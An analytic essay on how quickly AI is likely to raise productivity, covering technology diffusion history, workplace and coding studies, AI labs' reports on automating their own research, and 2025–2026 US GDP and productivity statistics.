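Suppose a technology will raise productivity by 10 percent once everyone uses it, and adoption follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve in Korinek and colleagues' model. Adoption grows fastest at 50 percent. If it takes T years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the share of adopters grows by about 1.1/T a year at the midpoint. If T is 10, adoption rises by about 11 percentage points a year, which raises productivity by about 1.1 percent of its starting level each year.

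| Share of firms using the technology | Growth contribution if the rise takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 points a year | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.13 |

A contribution of 1.1 points would be easy to see in US data, but one of 0.4 points could be mistaken for an ordinary fluctuation for years. In either case, the effect is almost undetectable while adoption is at 1 percent.

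By the same arithmetic, a technology that spreads in ten years would eventually have to multiply output about ninefold to produce explosive growth, taking an economy from 2 percent a year to a peak of 30 percent. A technology that spreads in thirty years would have to multiply output about 750-fold. This calculation assumes the eventual gain is fixed. If AI keeps improving while firms adopt it, the gain grows too, which is how Cunningham's model combines slow adoption with fast growth.

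Factory electrification shows where the formula can mislead. A logistic curve through 5 percent in 1899 and 78 percent in 1929 passes 50 percent in 1920 and takes 31 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, which matches the record of adoption well. But because the curve is symmetrical, the formula gives about the same productivity growth in the 1910s as in the 1920s, when nearly all of it came in the 1920s. Productivity growth depended on the share of factories that had rearranged their work around motors, and that share rose later. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also found that diffusion no longer follows a logistic curve when it is measured by how intensively adopters use a technology.

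### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call their explanation the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology spends money and staff time on training, adapting software and reorganising work. This spending is an investment because it pays off over many years, but national accounts record little of it as such. They count software that firms buy, for example, but not the months employees spend learning to work differently.

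A hypothetical firm has enough staff and equipment to produce 100 units of output a year. For four years it diverts 5 percent of those resources to preparing for AI, and from the fifth year the new way of working produces 3 extra units a year.

| | Before | Years 1–4 | Year 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output sold | 100 | 95 | 103 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 95 | 103 |
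| Productivity with the investment counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In years 1 to 4, statisticians see the same inputs producing less, so measured productivity is too low. As *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes it, the innovation can at first seem to hurt productivity growth. In year 5 measured productivity jumps by 8 percent, which is too high. The extra 3 units are the return on an asset that took 20 units to build, but the asset does not appear among the recorded inputs, so statisticians count its return as a productivity gain. If AI also makes the firm better at its work in other ways, that additional gain raises the last row of the table too.

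The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because productivity can dip either when firms are preparing for a boom or when they are wasting money on tools that don't help. To tell which is happening, economists need separate evidence on what firms are building, such as their spending on training or how much investors value them beyond their recorded assets.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

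The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on this history to argue that AI will spread only as fast as organisations adapt, however fast the technology improves. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapons. It was clear whether a bomb had worked, and the consequences were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Before a capable system has much economic effect, companies have to build products around it, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the laws that govern its use. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet.

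They also argue that some definitions of AGI cannot apply to a system when it is released. If AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, whether a system qualifies depends partly on what people allow it to do. For example, an AI system cannot do a medical researcher's whole job if society will not let it run large experiments on patients. Under such a definition, people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, after it had spread.

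This is a good argument against treating the arrival date of AGI as the start of an economic boom, but it is less convincing as evidence that the lag will last decades. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the internet barely affected GDP. That is hard to reconcile with ICT's contribution of 1.79 points a year after 1995, although that figure covers all computing and telecoms equipment. They also concede that AI might eventually improve itself without limit, and that this could have some sudden effects even if wider adoption stayed slow.

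One of the three main replies, from the National Academies, is that many businesses already have the computing power and cloud services AI runs on, whereas electricity could not spread until power stations and transmission lines were built. But access to electric power did not by itself change the work at the Taftville mill, which left its looms where they were after installing the motor.

AI might also help with its own adoption. An AI system can convert old databases, write the software that connects it to a firm's other systems, and teach employees to use it, whereas a dynamo could not redraw a factory's floor plan. If AI did half of the preparatory work in the J-curve example, measured output would fall to 97.5 instead of 95. It would do less to reduce delays caused by licensing rules, legal liability or managers who don't want to change.

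The third reply is that AI might replace workers without anyone redesigning their jobs. An AI employee that reads the same emails, uses the same software and answers to the same manager could start work in an unchanged office. Electric motors replaced steam engines in this way, and the gains were small until factories changed around them. But power was a minor cost for most factories, whereas wages are the largest cost for most offices, so replacing workers directly could save a lot before any redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements". They expect firms will need to test a system carefully before trusting it if its output varies unpredictably. The disagreement is therefore largely about reliability, and better systems could settle it either way.

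### What a few past technologies can establish

Steam, electricity and computers all eventually mattered a great deal, but for decades they had little visible effect on national productivity figures. So if a technology has produced no visible gains a few years after its release, that is weak evidence that it never will.

A slow start is not evidence that productivity gains will come. Historians study steam and electricity because they succeeded, and Fink and colleagues chose technologies that both rich and poor countries went on to use widely. Inventions that started slowly and then faded are missing from the record, so we can't tell from it how often a slow start leads to a productivity boom.

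Earlier technologies do not give a reliable estimate of AI's lag either. The lags of roughly 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for personal computers suggest a trend towards 20 or fewer, but they depend on the starting dates. Steam's lag grows to almost 140 years if counted from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, and the computer's to about 45 if counted from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s. A 20-year lag for AI would end in 2032 if counted from the advances in image recognition of 2012, and in 2042 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

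David sets limits on the comparison in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, where he stresses that the move from one technology to another depends on circumstances and earlier choices. American factories reorganised in the 1920s, when power was cheap, wages were high and conditions favoured investment. Had immigration continued or power stayed expensive, the same motors might have taken longer to raise productivity.

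## Experiments and workplace studies: from faster tasks to finished output

Earlier technologies aren't a reliable guide to the lag for AI, so this section looks at what happens when people use AI at work today. Researchers can compare similar work done with and without it. In software, they can also track work from writing code to publishing a product, because each step leaves a dated record. Programmers who use AI agents change several times as many lines of code as before, but the number of products they publish rises much less. In the main app stores, total use has not increased despite a surge of new apps.

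### Early trials

The first wave of studies mostly tested chatbots and autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a programmer types. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, cite a review in which most estimated productivity gains fall between 15 and 50 percent, across work such as coding, customer support, law, consulting and writing. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that developers in randomised trials of coding tools finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster. They also note that in writing and customer support the gains went mainly to less experienced workers, and that people did worse when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

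These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern tools that many programmers have since replaced, although growth estimates such as Aghion and Bunel's still rely on studies from that period. Completing an isolated task faster also does not necessarily increase a firm's annual output.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

For its 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers list 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use the AI tools available from February to June 2025, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

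In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with the same method, involving 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. For the returning developers, this means about 22 percent more tasks per hour, with an interval from 8 percent fewer to 61 percent more.

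METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial missed some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

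The trial is reasonable evidence that AI became more useful to these developers during 2025, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. The same problem will affect any later trial that asks people to give up a tool they depend on, so recent studies mostly observe what happens when developers start using AI.

### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues studied one such case, a business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program that colleagues normally review before merging.

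The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company had roughly reached its target, but other things changed over those months too. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using it, then subtracted the change among other developers whose AI use had not changed in the same period. Only 564 developers had enough months of data for this comparison.

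| What the estimate measures | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Rise in the average per active developer | 2.09 |
| Effect of AI at April 2026 levels of use, with a control for the mandate | 1.72 |
| The same effect, with controls for every calendar month (the main estimate) | 1.46 |
| Average effect over all the months after adoption, with the same monthly controls | 1.22 |
| Average effect, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 or 1.18 |

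The last row comes from two methods designed for cases where people adopt at different times, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but nobody assigned AI to developers at random, and developers with more to do may have used it more. The study provides good evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests, but does not establish whether the increase was nearer 15 or 50 percent.

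He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, although some of the fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. METR's first trial, in which developers worked on established projects, fits this pattern.

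By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on its main AI coding tool, up from $42 the previous July. The main estimate is that about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests would not have happened without AI, so each extra one cost about $61 in tool spending. By comparison, a hypothetical engineer who costs $10,000 a month and makes 21 pull requests costs about $470 per pull request. The extra pull requests were therefore good value if they were worth as much as the rest.

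The added code still needed review. The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers, which went from checking 19 percent of pull requests to 84 percent. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses faults that take months to appear.

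### From lines of code to software that people use

Merged pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, through to the publication of new versions. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a published version of a program.

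| Percentage change | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Agents that work unattended | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | not reported |
| Total for all three | 1,628 | 290 | about 180 | 148 | about 50 | about 30 |

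The May 2026 working paper by Demirer and colleagues has two headline figures, 180 percent more coding activity and 30 percent more releases. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* brought them to a wider audience in September. Each figure is a sum of effects estimated for different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025. The total for releases includes no effect from unattended agents, because these could not publish software themselves.

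The release figure is uncertain because results differed between tools. Developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published 29 percent more releases, while those who adopted comparable tools from GitHub and OpenAI published about as many as before. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or had attracted more skilled programmers. To check their method, they studied developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI features, and found that commits settled about 23 percent higher. Some of the measured gains may therefore arise because people adopt new tools when they are about to do more work, although this is unlikely to explain a doubling of commits.

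Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains as a chain of bottlenecks. At every stage people have to do something with the output of the stage before, such as testing the code, reviewing it or deciding that it is ready to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between that output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If people put in the same effort as before, their estimates imply

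output of a stage = [0.75 × (output of the previous stage)^−3 + 0.25]^(−1/3)

where every quantity is relative to its level before AI. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting this into the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, and repeating the step gives 1.30 times as many commits, 1.19 times as many pull requests, 1.13 times as many projects and 1.09 times as many releases. The measured figure for releases was 1.10.

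Under the same formula, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only 9.5 percent, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all that faster typing alone could. Agents did better because they also help at later stages, for example by preparing whole pull requests. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised, and two free parameters can fit five data points fairly easily. But the model suggests that further gains depend on automating testing, review and publication, and that writing more code would add little.

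Review is also a visible bottleneck outside He and colleagues' company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories of AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For developers classed as running fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has also become the constraint inside Anthropic.

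Software has value only if someone uses it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, to about 13,000 a month. Demirer and colleagues added up the use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on iPhones and downloads elsewhere. The total stayed flat or fell in all three stores where they could measure it.

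They conclude that the extra apps have done little for consumers, partly because a growing share find almost no audience. On iPhones, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 percent, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Some users may also have found an app that suits them better, even though total use did not change. Three months is a short time for a new product to find customers, and app stores exclude the software that firms buy or write for themselves.

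### Whether the gains come from practice or better models

He and colleagues found gains that grew for months after adoption, as did Demirer and colleagues, but the two teams explain them differently. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, kept rising as they used it more, and was about double after nine months. He and colleagues compare this with earlier computer investments, which paid off once firms had reorganised and workers had learned new skills.

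Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth to better models. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, gains fell and then levelled off, and rose sharply only when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the model behind it did not change, had no later rise.

The length of the adoption lag depends on whether the gain comes mostly from practice or from better models. A firm that starts next year will need many months to catch up if practice matters most, but will get most of the gain soon after starting if better models do. Demirer et al. provide the better test of the two because they follow people who adopted at the same time through several models. He et al. acknowledge that they cannot separate the two causes. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no new model,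 they found one as large as those after actual releases.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

The companies that build these systems also use them for AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on this use. The companies are measuring their own products, and outsiders cannot check most of the figures.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had an automated research intern. By this it means AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to build a more capable system, an automated researcher, by 2028.

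OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its agents did on tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, but each intervention uses some of the time the agent was meant to save.

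By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. This figure measures running time rather than output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also reports that each researcher runs more experiments than before, but its computing power grew considerably over the same period. OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as these figures.

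Anthropic describes a similar change. Citing the company's *When AI builds itself*, the news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of that code. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

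None of these figures gives the speed of research. In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two statements fit together, as a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law shows. If one part of a job takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

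1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times, as fast. The true figure may be higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. An eightfold speedup in writing code alone would double the speed of research only if coding had taken up 57 percent of a researcher's time.

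Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, is more optimistic. Using several standard economic models, he infers from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. Demirer and colleagues' results also cast doubt on it. In their data, the agents that work alongside a developer multiplied lines of code by 8.4, about the same as at Anthropic, but only doubled commits and raised releases by a fifth. Kwa's assumption would badly overstate the gain in these public projects, though AI laboratories may differ.

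Staff surveys have not settled the question. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on an internal survey about AI research. METR reviewed the report and judged that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive, which they thought was too high and which has the same weakness.

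A more independent measure comes from OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. Epoch AI asked AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. The models estimated that on a small but growing share of the days people worked on the project, one person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours to write by hand. These estimates come from AI and cover engineering rather than research.

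### Agents given a whole research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding kind of work. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further money for experiments, and web access. The human researchers then graded its results as they would a conference submission.

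The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They started with sensible ideas, much like those of the original authors, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same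 ways.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are known sceptics about rapid change who wrote the essay arguing that AGI is not a milestone, but the team published the reviews so that others can judge. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may soon give a different result.

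This result is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because an intern by OpenAI's definition works on well-defined tasks, whereas these agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Together, the two results suggest that AI can do much of the work in a research project but still needs someone to choose the direction and recognise a dead end. It is unclear how much this limits AI companies. Agents have already beaten human experts at some narrow, automatically scored tasks, such as training a small language model faster, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development consists of such tasks and how much depends on open-ended research.

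There is less evidence from other sciences. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude designed proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common early step in developing a drug. Laboratory tests confirmed designs for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). This is again a company's test of its own product. The success rate measures what the system can do but doesn't indicate how much sooner patients would have a drug, because years of trials follow the design stage.

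### Using these results to estimate national output

The formula behind the task-based growth estimates includes a cost saving per task, which each of these studies could supply. The next table multiplies each saving by 0.072, the product of the other three factors in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030. This assumes that every affected task in the economy gains as much as software did.

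| Source of the saving | Measured gain | Saving in logs | Implied rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 18% less time per task | 0.20 | 1.4% |
| He and colleagues, main estimate | 1.46 times as many pull requests | 0.38 | 2.7% |
| Demirer and colleagues, coding activity | 180% more commits | 1.03 | 7.4% |
| Demirer and colleagues, finished versions | 30% more releases | 0.26 | 1.9% |

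The last two rows come from the same research, and the choice between them changes the national estimate fourfold. Releases are the better measure because GDP counts final products, but they may still overstate the gain if nobody uses the extra versions. Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.45 is somewhat higher than the release data support, but it could be reasonable for 2030 if AI takes over more of the later stages.

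A randomised trial gives the most reliable estimate of the time saved on a particular task, as long as people are willing to work without AI. It doesn't show how many tasks in the economy are similar or how many firms will use the tool. The single-company study by He and colleagues includes the reorganisation that a trial leaves out, such as the move to automated review. But that company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and they regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. Demirer and colleagues have data on far more people and come closest to measuring finished output, but only in software, which they consider by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

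OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are most useful as an early sign of how much work skilled people will hand over to AI when the tools are good and cost is hardly a concern. Most employers don't work under those conditions. Kirgis and colleagues' test is evidence about the share of tasks AI can do at all. It doesn't measure how much time AI saves, because an agent that fails at a project may still save a researcher weeks on parts of it.

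Studies of individual workers or firms cannot measure the effects on everyone else. A company that ships twice as many features may only be winning customers from its rivals, which raises its own output but not the industry's. In the app stores, supply grew while total use stayed flat, which is consistent with this. The economy can also gain more than the firm does, because cheaper software lowers costs for every business that buys it, and those savings would appear in the output of retailers, banks and hospitals.

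## What national statistics show so far

Gains inside firms affect growth forecasts only if they raise the output of the whole economy. US statistics so far show a large effect from building AI infrastructure and at most a small one from using AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a review written for the Federal Reserve Board, reports that investment in data centres and their equipment has risen sharply, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI.

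They think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change is still to come. They also find that AI has already raised the prices of memory chips, other data centre inputs and software. Together, these increases have raised headline inflation.

Carollo and colleagues published the paper on 12 November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. The paper is preliminary staff research and does not represent the Federal Reserve's view.

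The latest figures support their point about timing. Labour productivity in US business outside farming has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The faster growth began about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI were the main cause, growth should have been fastest recently, when firms were using it most. But BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is no faster than the average since 2019. Something else may have slowed productivity growth that year and hidden a gain from AI, but the figures show no acceleration.

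### The third quarter of 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent from July to September. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3 percent. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew about 1.1 percent in those three months. According to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026), this was the fastest quarterly growth in three years.

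| Growth in the third quarter of 2026, annual rate | First estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| GDP in current dollars | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Real gross domestic income | – | 4.4% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business spending on equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Consumer spending plus private fixed investment | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Labour productivity, business outside farming | 3.6% | not yet revised |

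Building an AI data centre counts as investment in GDP at once, but using AI raises GDP later, and only if firms then produce more or better goods and services.

The third-quarter figures mostly reflect the building of AI infrastructure. Business investment has grown at double-digit rates for three quarters in a row. After the first estimate, some economists told Reuters that growth so dependent on AI spending probably did not give a true picture of the economy (Business Standard, *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*). Consumer spending also grew quickly. Khaleej Times attributes most of that growth to richer households whose shares had risen in value, so some of it may be an indirect result of enthusiasm about AI.

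The upward revision added 0.9 points to real GDP growth but only 0.6 points to growth in current dollars, so about a third of it came from lower measured inflation. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices. If prices rose less than first estimated, the same spending bought more software.

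The productivity figure of 3.6 percent looks more like an effect of using AI, since output rose at a rate of 3.7 percent and hours worked at only 0.1 percent. But output per hour also rises when suppliers fill a rush of orders with their existing staff. The productivity release came out before the GDP revision, so if hours stay the same, the revised productivity figure will probably be about a point higher. That would add about a quarter of a point to productivity growth over the year, which would still be close to the average since 2019.

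One strong quarter is also weak evidence of the trend. Growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. It was 2.1 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, using the August figure for the first. Including the strong quarter, the four-quarter average is about 2.2 percent, an ordinary rate for the United States. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites an early estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

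### Why imported chips add little to GDP

GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract the imported part of spending on data centres. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, with $600 million going to imported chips and servers and $400 million to American construction, cooling and power equipment, investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $600 million, so GDP rises by $400 million. The subtraction only removes foreign production that was counted in investment, and buying the chips doesn't reduce American production. Imported servers that sit in a warehouse also leave GDP unchanged, because they add the same amount to inventories and imports.

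Jason Furman of Harvard University made a widely quoted estimate that about 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025 came from data centres and related investment. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* points out that such calculations do not deduct imported equipment. If 60 percent of the spending went on imports, as in the example, the share would fall from 90 to 36 percent. Without AI, growth would have fallen by less than that, because some of the builders and money would have gone to other projects.

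The economist James Hamilton made the same point about the first estimate for the third quarter in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). AI investment contributed a lot to GDP growth, but its net contribution was smaller because much of the money bought imports. The main change from the second quarter was a rise in inventories, the goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI investment, so economists have to estimate it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. From 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, these categories contributed meaningfully to growth, led by software and computers. Their net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter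 because imports offset much of the investment whenever they rose sharply.

Each available series is imperfect. Technology companies' capital spending includes projects unrelated to AI and leaves out the growing amount of data-centre space they lease. The Census Bureau's construction figures cover the buildings but not the equipment, which is worth more. Figures for computer equipment include ordinary office machines. Consumer spending plus private fixed investment grew at 5.8 percent in the third quarter, but this total counts imported chips in full, so it measures American demand better than American production.

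Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending on data centres goes from 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP in a year, it adds up to half a percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 1.5 percent, it grows only as fast as the economy and does not raise the next year's growth rate. Any further boost has to come from what firms do with the computing power.

### The case that AI is already raising productivity

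Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, argued in February 2026 that the gains had begun to arrive. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his figures. Officials had revised job growth down by about 403,000 positions while output had grown strongly, implying higher output per worker. He estimated productivity growth at about 2.7 percent for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and thought firms were moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". He acknowledged that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters. He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

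The economist Alex Imas reached a similar view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* He had written that the gains found in workplace studies were not yet visible in aggregate data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the figures, he wrote that he now saw signs of those gains.

Later data weakened part of Brynjolfsson's argument. He cited growth of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the first official estimate was 1.4 percent and the current one is 0.2 percent. A government shutdown explains some of the weakness. The 3.5-point gap is an annual rate, so output that quarter was about 0.9 percent lower than he assumed. This would lower his productivity figure by about 0.2 points if he compared yearly averages, or 0.9 points if he compared the end of one year with the end of the next. Mint's estimate for 2025 was 1.9 percent.

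Strong output growth with little hiring is also fairly common. According to Mint, output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Tighter immigration policy could have contributed this time by removing workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. In a hypothetical economy, 90 workers produce 100 units each and 10 produce 50 each. If two of the less productive workers leave, total output falls by about 1 percent, but output per worker rises by about 1 percent even though no one produces more than before.

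Mint cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found underlying productivity gains were close to zero, excluding the effect of the investment boom. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), then the bank's president, described AI's effect on productivity growth as still uncertain.

Comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national total, because any productivity gains from AI should appear first where people can use it most. Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by exposure to AI. The most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, seems to have faster productivity growth than the groups containing retail or construction. But the trends in all three have been fairly consistent over time, so generative AI probably did not cause the difference.

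Brynjolfsson also found a drop of about 16 percent in new hiring in AI-related sectors, although technology companies were cutting back after overhiring in earlier years. Another possible sign is labour's share of non-farm business output, which fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower that share, but it falls whenever pay rises more slowly than the value of output.

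Overall, Carollo and colleagues' reading fits the evidence better, but Brynjolfsson could still be right about the direction. San Francisco Fed researchers quoted in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish business article, suggest that the economy may be in the early stages of a boom like that of the 1990s, which would become clear only in hindsight.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Published adoption rates range from under a fifth to over two thirds, depending on whom the survey asks.

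| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, Census Bureau | End of 2025 | About 18% |
| Businesses using AI, executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| US workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Share of US working hours in which people use AI | Late 2025 | Just under 6% |

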